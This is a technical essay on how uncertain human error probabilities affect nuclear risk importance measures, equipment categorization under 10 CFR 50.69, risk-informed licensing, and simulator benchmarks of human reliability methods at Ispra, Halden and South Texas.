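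RAW cannot exceed 1/H, so an error with an HEP of 0.5 cannot have a RAW above 2, however much of the risk it causes. In the bottom row, H1 is involved in 93% of the risk, but its RAW is only 1.9. An analyst who leaves a screening value of 0.5 in the model therefore raises the error in the Fussell-Vesely ranking and lowers it in the RAW ranking.

RAW can also be written as 1 + a(1 − H) / total. The total is the same for every failure in a plant, and 1 − H is close to 1 for small HEPs, so RAW and Birnbaum put errors with small HEPs in almost the same order. An analyst with poor data can hope to get that order right. Samanta and colleagues ranked individual human errors at Surry by the difference in core melt probability between an error happening and not happening, which is Birnbaum importance. Repeated errors on three sets of the amplifiers that feed the reactor protection system ranked near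 the top, as did valves left closed after a pump test.

Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, argue for plotting each failure by its Birnbaum importance and its probability, instead of by Fussell-Vesely and RAW as is usual. The two researchers, who work for the Finnish nuclear regulator, show that

RAW ≈ 1 + Fussell-Vesely × (1/H − 1),

so anyone who knows H and one of the measures can calculate the other. Their alternative suits uncertain HEPs well, because a mistake in H moves the point along one axis and leaves it where it was on the other.

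A high Birnbaum value does not by itself justify spending money. If crews fail at H2 only once in a million attempts, the plant has little to gain from training them further. The analyst can calculate H2's Birnbaum value without estimating its HEP, but the owner still needs a rough estimate to decide whether training is worth the money.

### Why every measure depends on the rest of the model

The slope for H1 is the frequency of losing the water supply, 0.1 per year, times the probability that the backup pumps fail, 0.001. If the analyst's estimate of the pump failure probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the slope is wrong by the same factor. In this case, at least, both numbers come from events that engineers can count.

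The Birnbaum importance of H2 is its slope, 0.01 × H3, so it depends on another HEP. It rises tenfold if H3 is 0.2 instead of 0.02, and about 25-fold if the two errors are highly dependent. When human errors share a cutset, uncertainty in the probability of one therefore makes the importance of the other uncertain. If an error is the only human error in its cutsets, its importance depends only on hardware failure probabilities and initiating event frequencies.

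The three ratios also change whenever anything else alters the total. Raising H1 to 0.1 cuts the RAW of H2 from 41 to 15 and its Fussell-Vesely importance from 0.20 to 0.07, although nothing in sequence B has changed. Laitonen and Niemelä show a larger change in a system with a pipe, a valve and a pump in a single line. Adding a second valve and pump in parallel cuts the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe is unchanged, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400. Its Birnbaum importance remains 1, because a broken pipe disables the system in both designs.

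For the same reason, importance values are hard to compare between plants. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* reports that in American PRAs of pressurized water reactors, the failure to switch the pumps over to recirculated water, the same action as H2, accounted for 1% to 16% of the core damage frequency, with an average of 6%. As with the sensitivity ratios for Oconee and LaSalle, the percentages do not show how much of that spread comes from real differences between plants.

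### Sorting equipment under 10 CFR 50.69

American regulations have long labelled equipment "safety-related" if the plant needs it to handle any of a fixed list of accidents that designers must assume. The label brings extra requirements for quality assurance, testing and reporting. In 2004 the NRC adopted section 50.69 of its regulations, which lets owners choose to sort equipment by its significance for safety as well. An owner can then drop many of the extra requirements for safety-related equipment of low significance, but must still have reasonable confidence that the equipment will work.

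The rule, in the eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components for nuclear power reactors*, contains no numerical thresholds. It requires a peer-reviewed PRA that covers, at a minimum, accidents that start inside the plant while it is at full power. A panel of plant experts must decide the sorting, which must also account for events and operating conditions that the PRA leaves out.

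The thresholds are in guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association. Under NEI's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), a component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if any of these holds:

- its Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005
- the highest RAW for any of its own failures is above 2
- the highest RAW for a common-cause event, in which it fails together with similar components, is above 20.

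In NEI's example, a valve has a total Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.011 and a RAW of 1.7, but the RAW for all three valves of its kind failing to open is 54. The valve qualifies on two of the three tests.

NEI took these numbers from earlier applications. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had already pointed out that cut-offs differed between applications and that nobody knew how they related to core damage frequency (*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, 2000). A fixed fraction is also more lenient at a riskier plant. At the imaginary plant, a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005 corresponds to 2.5e-8 per year. If the plant's total were ten times higher, a component could contribute 2.5e-7 per year before reaching the threshold.

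The sorting applies to equipment, not operator actions, but HEPs affect the equipment's scores. NEI therefore has analysts recalculate the measures with all HEPs at their 95th percentiles, and again at their 5th percentiles. The stated purpose is to ensure that the PRA's assumptions are not "masking the importance" of a component. Analysts do the same for common-cause failures, and repeat the human error runs in the fire PRA if the plant has one.

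The imaginary plant shows why both directions matter. We assume its HEPs are medians with an error factor of 10. The table covers two pieces of equipment. One is the valve shared by the backup pumps in sequence A. The other is a pump that fails once in 100 attempts and contributes 2e-8 per year to sequence C, which involves no human error.

| Fussell-Vesely importance | HEPs at 5th percentile | HEPs as estimated | HEPs at 95th percentile |
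|---|---|---|---|
| Pump in sequence C | 0.0064 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 |
| Valve in sequence A | 0.0032 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |

The pump's importance exceeds the threshold only when the analyst lowers the HEPs, which removes much of the human error that masked it. Its RAW never reaches 2, so only the low run identifies it. The valve matters when the operators fail to find other water, so its importance falls when the HEPs are lowered. An analyst whose HEPs were ten times too low would calculate an importance of 0.0032 for the valve and would need the high run to bring it above the threshold. The valve's RAW stays above 30 in all three columns, though, so the analyst could have identified it from RAW anyway.

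Sensitivity runs count for less than the main calculation. If a component exceeds a threshold with the original HEPs, the expert panel must accept it as safety-significant. If it exceeds the threshold only in a sensitivity run, the panel sees the result and an explanation, and may still place the component in the low-significance group.

Sorting failures into two groups is easier than ranking them when HEPs are uncertain. As H1 goes from 0.001 to 0.1, its Fussell-Vesely importance varies 29-fold, but it never falls below 0.024 and its RAW never falls below 7.4. H1 would be significant by NEI's thresholds anywhere in that range. H4's Fussell-Vesely importance would reach 0.005 only if H4 exceeded 0.25, and the chance of that is about 1% if H4 has a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 10. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements*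 (2008) turns this into a general method. The analyst runs a Monte Carlo calculation and counts how often each component falls into each category. Components that cross a threshold in a large share of the draws need a closer look.

### Groups of errors and missing errors

Each measure changes one failure at a time, so its results are of little use for judging the effect of several failures together. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group, and concluded that some common measures are therefore not realistic measures of sensitivity.

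In the imaginary plant, H2 and H3 each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.20, and the pair also has 0.20 because the two errors share one sequence. H1 and H2 have 0.20 each too, but that pair has 0.40. H2 has a RAW of 41 and H3 has a RAW of 11, while core damage frequency would be 2,000 times higher if both errors were certain. No rule for adding or multiplying the separate values gives the right answer for both pairs, so the analyst has to go back to the cutsets.

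Human errors that are unimportant individually can also be important as a group. If the plant had a hundred sequences like D, each with its own human error, each error would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.0002 and a RAW of 1.02. As a group, they would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.02 and a RAW of 2.9, both above NEI's thresholds for a single component.

The Surry ranking shows that a model's level of detail can determine where an error ranks. The eighth-ranked item is a single event in which workers leave all eight air vents closed on a set of heat exchangers. If the analysts had entered eight independent errors instead, the slope for each vent would have included the probabilities of the other seven as factors, and none would have ranked near the top.

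NEI's final test covers components as a group. The analyst multiplies the failure probability of every low-significance component by a factor of perhaps 3 to 5, all at the same time, and checks that the increase in risk stays within the NRC's limits. If it does not, the owner may have to halve the Fussell-Vesely threshold and sort the equipment again. The ACRS had called an earlier draft's justification for a factor of five weak, according to an NRC meeting transcript. The final version requires that the plant's monitoring be able to detect that much deterioration and that the factor not push the risk over the limits. Taken literally, the second condition would let an owner choose a factor that the plant is sure to pass, so the protection comes from the monitoring.

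In Top Event Prevention Analysis, analysts get around the problem by looking for combinations of working equipment that are enough to prevent the accident. Youngblood (1998) compared this method with importance measures in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*. The ACRS reported that some plant owners had adopted the method and were using no importance measures.

Vesely replied to Cheok, Parry and Sherry in the same journal, and they answered in the one-page *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications'* (1998). According to Laitonen and Niemelä, the exchange included the view that Fussell-Vesely and RAW have no direct relation, which their formula seems to contradict. The disagreement disappears once the HEP is specified, because the formula relates the two measures for any given HEP. H1, H2 and H3 have the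 same Fussell-Vesely importance but three different RAWs because their HEPs differ.

Importance measures can rank only the failures that the model contains. At LaSalle, a ranking of human errors would leave out nearly all the maintenance mistakes, because the analysts had removed them from the model. The ACRS warned that incomplete treatment of human performance also distorts the measures for everything else, since the missing errors are left out of the total risk. Software can create the same gap by discarding rare cutsets. If it discards every cutset that includes a component, that component appears to have no effect on risk, even if its failure would be very serious. NEI warns analysts who calculate RAW from a stored list of cutsets to check for this.

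The usual importance measures also leave out timing. *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet in Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2025), a study from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, notes that conventional models treat a component as either working or failed. They simplify operators in the same way, so a late action may count as no action. The study adds a measure that compares the expected time to a radioactive release with and without a given failure. Calculating it requires thousands of accident simulations instead of a list of cutsets.

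When the NRC accepted NEI's method for trial use in 2006, it noted that PRAs typically leave out common causes that disable several different systems, such as a kind of wear that develops across the plant under poorer maintenance. The method's final test cannot correct this omission, because multiplying the modelled failure probabilities by 3 or 5 does not add the missing events. The NRC therefore relies on owners to inspect and test low-significance equipment, look for shared causes when something fails, and correct them.

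## Comparing risks instead of stating absolute risk

Importance measures compare failures within one model. The argument for relying on comparisons is that a mistake in the HEPs affects both sides alike and so cancels out. Whether the mistake cancels depends on the claim. In a single study, analysts often rank accident sequences at the same plant, compare the safety of different plants or designs, and state a plant's core damage frequency, such as 5.0e-6 per year, which is not a comparison.

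### What has to cancel

If every HEP in the imaginary plant is too low by the same factor, the ratio between sequences A and D is still correct, because each contains one human error. As in the sensitivity study, however, sequence B grows with the square of the factor and sequence C does not change. With the original HEPs, C ranks first at 3e-6 per year against 1e-6 for B, but B's true frequency is higher than C's if the HEPs are more than 1.7 times too low. A shared bias therefore cancels only between sequences with the same number of human errors.

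If an analyst's mistakes about two HEPs are independent, they do not cancel when the HEPs are compared. If each HEP has an error factor of 10, their ratio has an error factor of 26, the same as their product, so the ratio is more uncertain than either HEP alone. Even with medians of 0.1 and 0.01, there is about a one in eight chance that the second HEP is larger.

Comparing two designs is harder if one replaces an operator with a machine. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant considers a device that automatically switches the pumps to recirculated water and fails 5 times in 1,000, the same rate assumed for the crew (H2). The table gives the plant's total when all the remaining HEPs are wrong by the same factor.

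| True HEPs, relative to the estimates | Total with manual switching | Total with automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times lower | 3.1e-6 | 3.2e-6 |
| The same | 5.0e-6 | 5.0e-6 |
| 10 times higher | 1.1e-4 | 2.3e-5 |

With the estimated HEPs, the two designs are equally safe. If those estimates are ten times too low, the automatic design is about five times safer, because the bias affects H2 in one design and nothing equivalent in the other. Comparisons between plants often use models from different analysts with different methods, so there is even less reason to expect the same bias in both models.

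Some comparisons do not depend on the HEP. If the owner replaces the backup pumps in sequence A with a system that fails half as often, the frequency of sequence A halves whatever H1 is. But the plant's total frequency falls by 5e-5 × H1, so an owner deciding whether the new system is worth its price still needs the HEP. The total itself is accurate only if the HEPs are roughly right, or if overestimates happen to offset underestimates.

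Swain and Guttmann wrote in the abstract of their 1980 draft that its HEPs should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and operating practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". They did not include calculating a plant's total risk, though analysts were using the draft to do that in their PRAs. Even the narrower claim is too strong when the choice of equipment determines whether a person or a machine does the job.

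### The 1978 review of WASH-1400

In July 1977, after a long dispute over WASH-1400, the NRC set up a review group of seven under the physicist H. W. Lewis. It included critics of the study, defenders of it and people who had taken no part in the dispute. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that the study was a conscientious and honest effort and that its use of event trees and fault trees was sound.

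Lewis and colleagues could not determine whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, because they found reasons for both and had no way to weigh them against each other. The probabilities might be too high because the WASH-1400 team had given operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975, and had adopted the regulators' habit of choosing cautious values. They might be too low because the team had treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have left out some accidents altogether.

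They were more confident that the error bounds were "greatly understated", although they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and faulty statistics. The operating record could not establish the core melt frequency either. Large commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, but there would be about a 5% chance of such a record even if the true frequency were one per hundred reactor-years. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the core melt probability was well below the upper limit set by operating experience.

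Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They pointed out that starting odds in horse racing are subjective, yet agree remarkably well with the results over many races. Unlike people who set odds, who see how every race ends, people who estimated HEPs for reactor accidents had almost no results to learn from.

They recommended that the NRC generally avoid using the method to determine absolute probabilities for a plant's subsystems unless analysts had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainties. Analysts could still use the method for a bounding analysis, which gives a limit instead of a best estimate, as when an analyst sets H4 to 1. They could also use it where no better information existed, if they properly qualified the results. This second exception could cover almost any HEP, so the recommendation limited how analysts reported their numbers more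 than which numbers they calculated.

The review was much more favourable about relative risk. WASH-1400 had shown that small pipe breaks, ordinary operating upsets and human errors contributed substantially to the total, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not yet reflect this. WASH-1400 had also found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melt at the pressurized water reactor it analysed. This ranking was enough to show that the valves deserved attention, even without an exact frequency, and by 1978 the reactors with this problem had already dealt with it.

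But in the same review, Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as WASH-1400 had concluded. Wrongly dismissing a class of accidents weakens the ranking because it distorts the other classes' shares of the risk, as leaving out a human error does.

### The industry's reply

EPRI, which the electricity industry funds, had already done its own review of WASH-1400. It sponsored a reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the consulting firm Science Applications. The firm found that the two reviews generally agreed, except on accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down and on whether WASH-1400's results were too high or too low. It concluded that the WASH-1400 mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. It also found the error bars,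 from the 5th to the 95th percentile, too small by a factor of 13.

*WASH-1400* (1981), a later paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with the operating records of American commercial reactors, all commercial reactors, and all commercial reactors plus the US Navy's. It put the same limit, a factor of 4, on how far the median could be too low. It also disputed the words "greatly understated" and held that the uncertainty could not have been understated by more than a factor of 4, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier factor of 13.

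The Navy's reactors add about 2,000 reactor-years of experience accumulated by 1978, but Lewis and colleagues had called its relevance to power plants questionable. The 1981 comparison also came before engineers discovered, in the mid-1980s, that about half the core at Three Mile Island had melted in the 1979 accident.

The industry had an interest in showing that reactors were safer than WASH-1400 implied, but that does not make the industry's calculation wrong. Both sides had studied WASH-1400 and agreed that its method was sound and its ranges too narrow, but they disagreed about whether its central result was too high. A factor of 12 is also larger than the gap between the categories that the NRC later used to judge changes in risk.

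### Rejection and return

Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, which includes one committee's review of a newer risk study. Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Lewis group, led that committee. It recalled that the commissioners had responded to the 1978 report with a press release that in effect rejected WASH-1400, and had told their staff to avoid its methods in regulation. Lewis and colleagues had asked the NRC to use the methods more. Regulators in Europe accepted the methods sooner, and Sweden and Germany changed the designs of some plants because of their own studies.

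The accident at Three Mile Island reversed the NRC's policy. The presidential commission that investigated it noted that WASH-1400 had found this type of accident to be the most probable at a similar reactor. Kouts's committee counted this as a confirmed prediction. The accident confirmed the ranking, but one accident could not show whether the predicted frequency was right. The committee thought the most important use of the method was to find the weaknesses of particular plants and estimate how much removing them would reduce risk.

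### Comparing plants in the 1990s

In November 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It received 75 submissions covering 108 reactors, which Camp, Dingman and colleagues compared in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. Boiling water reactors had lower core damage frequencies on average than pressurized water reactors, partly because they have more systems for adding water to the core. But the two groups overlapped considerably, and the differences between plants came from modelling assumptions and human error probabilities as well as design.

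Camp and colleagues examined one action closely. If a boiling water reactor loses its high-pressure pumps, the operators may have to lower the pressure in the reactor vessel so that other pumps can add water. The HEPs for failing to do this differed by several orders of magnitude between plants, and even those in the middle of the range differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. Much of the spread had reasonable causes. For example, one of the low values at the Cooper plant was for a slow accident in which the operators had up to four hours to act.

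The lowest value, at Susquehanna, came directly from its analysts' method, and many of that plant's other HEPs were also low. If the method lowered them all by a similar factor, the owner could still compare accident sequences that had one human error each. But any difference between Susquehanna's total and another plant's would have partly reflected the different methods used.

Modelling choices also changed which actions seemed important. In some accidents, the operators should block the automatic system that lowers the pressure. Only about 20% of the submissions for boiling water reactors listed this action as important, but many owners had given failure a very low probability or left the action out of the model. About half of the owners who modelled it found it important.

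Camp and colleagues warned that HEPs could be similar without being valid. An owner who assumed without much analysis that the plant was average would get a value close to everyone else's, and many owners had not carried out high-quality human reliability analyses. Such a shared bias would cancel in a comparison between plants, but the comparison would miss where a plant's crew or procedures were worse than average.

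### Numerical limits on changes to a plant

In August 1995 the NRC said in a policy statement that it would use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, alongside its traditional engineering rules. PRAs were to be as realistic as practicable. The NRC mentioned sensitivity studies, uncertainty analyses and importance measures, and said it would consider uncertainties when applying its numerical safety goals.

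The main guide that followed was Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in July 1998. The current revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers owners who want to change the requirements in their licence. If the change would raise the core damage frequency by less than 1e-6 per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total core damage frequency. If there are signs that the total is well above 1e-4, however, the focus shifts to lowering it. For an increase between 1e-6 and 1e-5, the owner must reasonably show that the total is below 1e-4. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for large early releases of radioactivity are ten times lower.

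A limit on the change in risk still depends on the PRA's absolute estimates, because a bias that cancels in a ratio does not cancel in a difference. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant wants to test the backup pumps less often, and this raises the probability that they fail from 0.001 to 0.0015. Sequence A becomes 50% more frequent whatever H1 is. But core damage frequency increases by 5e-5 × H1, and the NRC's response depends on that increase.

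| True value of H1 | Increase per year | New total per year | Treatment under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5e-7 | 5.5e-6 | Considered without a calculated total |
| 0.1 | 5e-6 | 1.9e-5 | Considered, because the total is below 1e-4 |
| 0.3 | 1.5e-5 | 4.9e-5 | Not normally considered |

The NRC has several protections against errors like this. It calls the lines between the categories "intentionally blurry" and reviews an application more closely as its result approaches a line. It lists human performance among the things analysts may reasonably model in different ways, and expects owners to show that another reasonable model would not change the conclusion. An owner must also keep several independent layers of protection, preserve safety margins and monitor the plant after the change. The layers must include enough defence against human error, so an owner cannot replace equipment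 with operator actions just because the HEPs are low.

The guide also suggests designing the change so that the main uncertainties do not affect the decision. At the imaginary plant, a change that affected only the equipment in sequence C would raise the core damage frequency by the same amount whatever the HEPs were, so the owner would not need to rely on bias in the HEPs cancelling out. The effect of most changes to backup systems does depend on the HEPs, because operators are often the next line of defence when the equipment fails.

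The NRC also warns that biases can differ between parts of the same model. Analysts often treat fires and earthquakes more cautiously than accidents that begin with an equipment failure. Adding the results together can distort the importance measures, much as leftover screening values do.

### New reactors under Part 53

Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants may use it instead of the older rules, which the NRC developed mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes PRA as largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how the owner plans for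 emergencies and security.

Part 53 keeps a fixed limit on radiation dose for the accidents that designers must assume. For other events, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an analysis with "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC. Core damage frequency does not suit every new design because some reactors use fuel that is already liquid. Applicants therefore propose their own metrics and objectives. In August 2026 the NRC published its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) on which of these are acceptable and invited comments until 21 September.

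This takes regulation further from the advice of 1978. An applicant must show that a calculated risk meets an objective, and there is no second plant to compare with, so errors in the estimate don't cancel. The NRC has also proposed "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for reactor safety assessments, which would leave less room to treat the thresholds as approximate. Many of the new designs are more automated, so their total risk estimates may at least depend less on HEPs.

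## Tests against crews and between analysts

An owner choosing which of two operator actions to improve can use inaccurate HEPs, as long as crews fail more often at the action with the higher HEP. Tests of human reliability analysis can therefore check whether the HEPs are accurate or only whether they rank the actions correctly. Gore and colleagues compared ASEP with 4,071 examination tasks, but they tested only one method and used individual operators rather than crews. Other researchers have had many teams of analysts estimate the same HEPs, and in two studies they also ran whole crews through the same accidents on a simulator.

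### Fifteen teams at Ispra

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised an exercise to compare the methods then in use and find out why their results varied. Poucet (1988) reports in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, drawn from industry, electricity companies, regulators and research institutes. All of them studied the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German pressurized water reactor. In a steam generator, hot reactor water flowing through thin tubes boils a separate supply of water.

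*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the organisers had to keep narrowing the task. At first each team analysed errors in routine testing and maintenance in its own way. Nobody could compare the results, because the teams had divided the work into different steps or concentrated on different parts of it. The organisers then gave every team the same two errors, failing to notice a faulty check valve and leaving vent valves open after a test. They also told the teams to use THERP and SLIM, a method that turns experts' ratings of a task's conditions into an HEP. The estimates still varied widely. Finally, the organisers specified a single error and did every step of the analysis except choosing the numbers. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained, partly because teams using THERP used different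 tables or different lines of the same table.

Even without the differences in modelling, the HEPs often differed by several orders of magnitude. Teams using the same method also disagreed considerably, though THERP users disagreed least. THERP and SLIM gave similar results, but this means little because some teams had used THERP's values to calibrate SLIM.

A separate task concerned a loss of outside power. The operators had 40 minutes to work out what to do before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. The organisers let the teams choose their methods, and many used HCR, which bases the HEP on the time available. HCR's estimates varied more than THERP's.

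The exercise could not show whether the probabilities or their order were right, because nobody compared them with what operators did. But disagreement between teams does set a minimum error. If two estimates of the same HEP differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The organisers compared single values without uncertainty ranges, so some of the estimates might have been compatible if the teams had stated how unsure they were.

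### Fourteen crews at Halden

In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* noted that the available methods rest on different assumptions and "often produce different results". The agency then supported a test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full-scale simulator of a pressurized water reactor's control room. The NRC published the overall results in 2014 as *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Fourteen licensed crews took part, and thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions with methods that included THERP, ASEP and SPAR-H. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had done.

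The crews faced two accidents, each in a standard and a harder version. In one, a steam generator tube breaks and reactor water leaks through it. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they must cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means letting hot water out through relief valves while pumping cold water in. The table lists some of the actions and how difficult the Halden staff rated them. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews' results were usable for the second accident.

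| Accident | Action | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tube | Notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking after it was closed | 7 of 7 | Very difficult |
| Broken tube, harder version | Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator without the usual radiation readings | 7 of 14 | Difficult |
| Broken tube, harder version | Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 2 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
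| Broken tube, standard version | Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Lost water supply, harder version | Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are empty, with two of three level readings wrong | 7 of 10 | Very difficult |
| Lost water supply, harder version | Start bleed and feed before core damage, after missing the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 | Somewhat difficult to difficult |
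| Lost water supply, standard version | Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are empty | 0 of 10 | Easy to somewhat difficult |

Failure often meant missing a deadline set by the researchers, who sometimes made it strict so that they could observe some failures. Every crew eventually found the damaged steam generator. Success could also be accidental. Three crews started bleed and feed in time despite the false readings, but two of them did so because they had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure to the level at which their procedure calls for bleed and feed.

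The probabilities were often wrong where the evidence was strongest. Many teams set the HEPs for the hardest actions too low. Both ASEP teams left out diagnosis. One gave the leaking valve an HEP of 0.025, and the other gave an HEP of 0.02 for isolating the damaged steam generator in the harder version. If 0.02 had been right, the chance of seven or more failures among fourteen crews would have been about 4 in a billion.

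The teams also disagreed with one another. Even without the highest and lowest HEP for each action, their estimates differed by a factor of about 100 on average for the broken tube, and by a factor of ten or slightly more for the lost water supply. A hundredfold spread corresponds to an error factor of 10, so an analyst using the draft handbook's usual factor of 3 would often have given a range that excluded other teams' estimates.

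The teams did better at ranking the actions by difficulty, at least as a group. Their HEPs for the broken tube decreased with difficulty across the four hardest actions, but did not clearly separate the easier ones. Individual teams did worse, often ranking the actions in an order that did not match the crews' difficulties. Some gave HEPs less than ten times apart to actions of very different difficulty. No crew failed at several of the easy actions, so the Halden staff ranked those by near misses and by how much trouble the crews seemed to have. For easy actions, the comparison is therefore partly between the analysts' judgments and the staff's.

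One error in ranking the actions by difficulty came from the usual treatment of dependence. Seven crews missed the deadline for starting bleed and feed when the level readings were wrong. All seven started it later, before core damage would have occurred, though one had only about a minute to spare. By then the level readings had become flat lines, which made it easier to see that the instruments had failed. Most analysis teams had used THERP's dependence rules, and as a group the teams rated the later action as harder than the earlier one, though it was easier.

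Seven successes are limited evidence against the rules. They are strong evidence against high dependence in this case but almost none against moderate dependence. Under high dependence, the later HEP would be at least 0.5, so the chance of all seven crews succeeding would be below 1%. Under moderate dependence, the HEP would be at least 1/7, and the chance could be as high as 34%. The NRC concluded that analysts should consider what new information the crew will receive, as well as whether the same people are working in the same place.

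No method gave consistently high or low HEPs. This is a problem for screening because, as the NRC pointed out, people often assume that methods such as ASEP and SPAR-H will produce safely high values. It also means that a team using one method will not usually be wrong in the same direction on every action, so sensitivity runs that move all HEPs together may exaggerate the effect of choosing the wrong method.

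Teams of analysts that described in detail how a crew might go wrong often foresaw the difficulties that crews actually had, and so could have told a plant's owner what to fix. Their HEPs were not necessarily better, because their methods gave little help in turning a convincing description into a number.

### What fourteen crews can show about an HEP of 0.001

Many HEPs in a PSA are around 0.001, far below the failure rates that Halden measured for its hardest actions. The table gives the chance that fourteen crews all succeed at an action, assuming their results are independent.

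| True HEP | Chance of no failures in 14 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 4% |

Fourteen successes in fourteen attempts make an HEP of 0.2 unlikely but barely distinguish 0.01 from 0.001. An analyst who first thought these two values equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 53%. The NRC started with a beta distribution that assumes very little, updated it with the crews' results, and got a 90% range from 0.0001 to 0.13 for no failures in fourteen attempts. Nearly any HEP an analyst might propose for a routine action falls in that range, so falling within it is weak support for an estimate.

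Showing that an HEP is no higher than 0.001, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 successes in a row. To reach that number, each of fourteen crews would have to face the accident more than 200 times, and they would soon learn it. Measuring an HEP of 0.001 to within a factor of about two would take around ten failures, and so about 10,000 attempts.

A small test can disprove a low HEP much more easily than it can confirm one. If the true value is 0.001, the chance of even one failure among fourteen crews is only 1.4%. Two failures would be very strong evidence that the HEP is too low for the conditions in the simulator.

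Researchers can also learn about a small HEP by testing crews in the rare conditions that make failure likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one loss of feedwater in a hundred comes with false level readings. If crews then miss the deadline 70% of the time, as they did at Halden, these cases alone add 0.007 to the average HEP. Ten crews are enough for a rough estimate of the 70%, and instrument records may show how often the readings are false. But the analyst has to think of the bad conditions first, and the Halden experiment did not test this because the researchers chose the conditions themselves.

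The simulator also had computer screens instead of the conventional panels in the crews' own control room, and the crews worked without one of their usual operators. These differences may have raised the failure rate for the hardest actions, so 70% is not necessarily the rate at the crews' home plant.

### Nine teams at an American plant

SPAR-H was the only method at Halden that two teams used in its standard form, so the researchers could not easily tell whether a poor estimate came from the method or the people using it. The NRC therefore ran a smaller study on the training simulator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams per method. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors, as they would for a real PSA.

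The NRC published the full results in 2016. Four crews faced three accidents, but one crew missed the easiest because of a simulator problem. In the table, the range that the crew results allow is a 90% range calculated the same way as at Halden.

| Action | Crews that failed | HEPs the crew results allow | Highest HEP from the nine teams, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump to protect their seals | 4 of 4 | 0.64 to 1 | 10 to 30 times |
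| Isolate a damaged steam generator after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 10 to 30 times |
| Start bleed and feed | 0 of 4 | 0.0005 to 0.36 | 10 to 30 times |
| Isolate a damaged steam generator in a standard accident | 0 of 3 | 0.0006 to 0.44 | about 1,000 times |

In the hardest scenario, the crews had seven to nine minutes after losing cooling water before the seals became too hot. All four stopped the main pumps, but none started the backup pump. They were busy with many alarms and had practised losing cooling water only as part of a power failure. Most teams of analysts set the HEP too low, and only the ASEP teams seemed to avoid this. At Halden, ASEP had produced some of the most striking underestimates because its users skipped diagnosis, so the method's accuracy depended on what the analyst decided to include.

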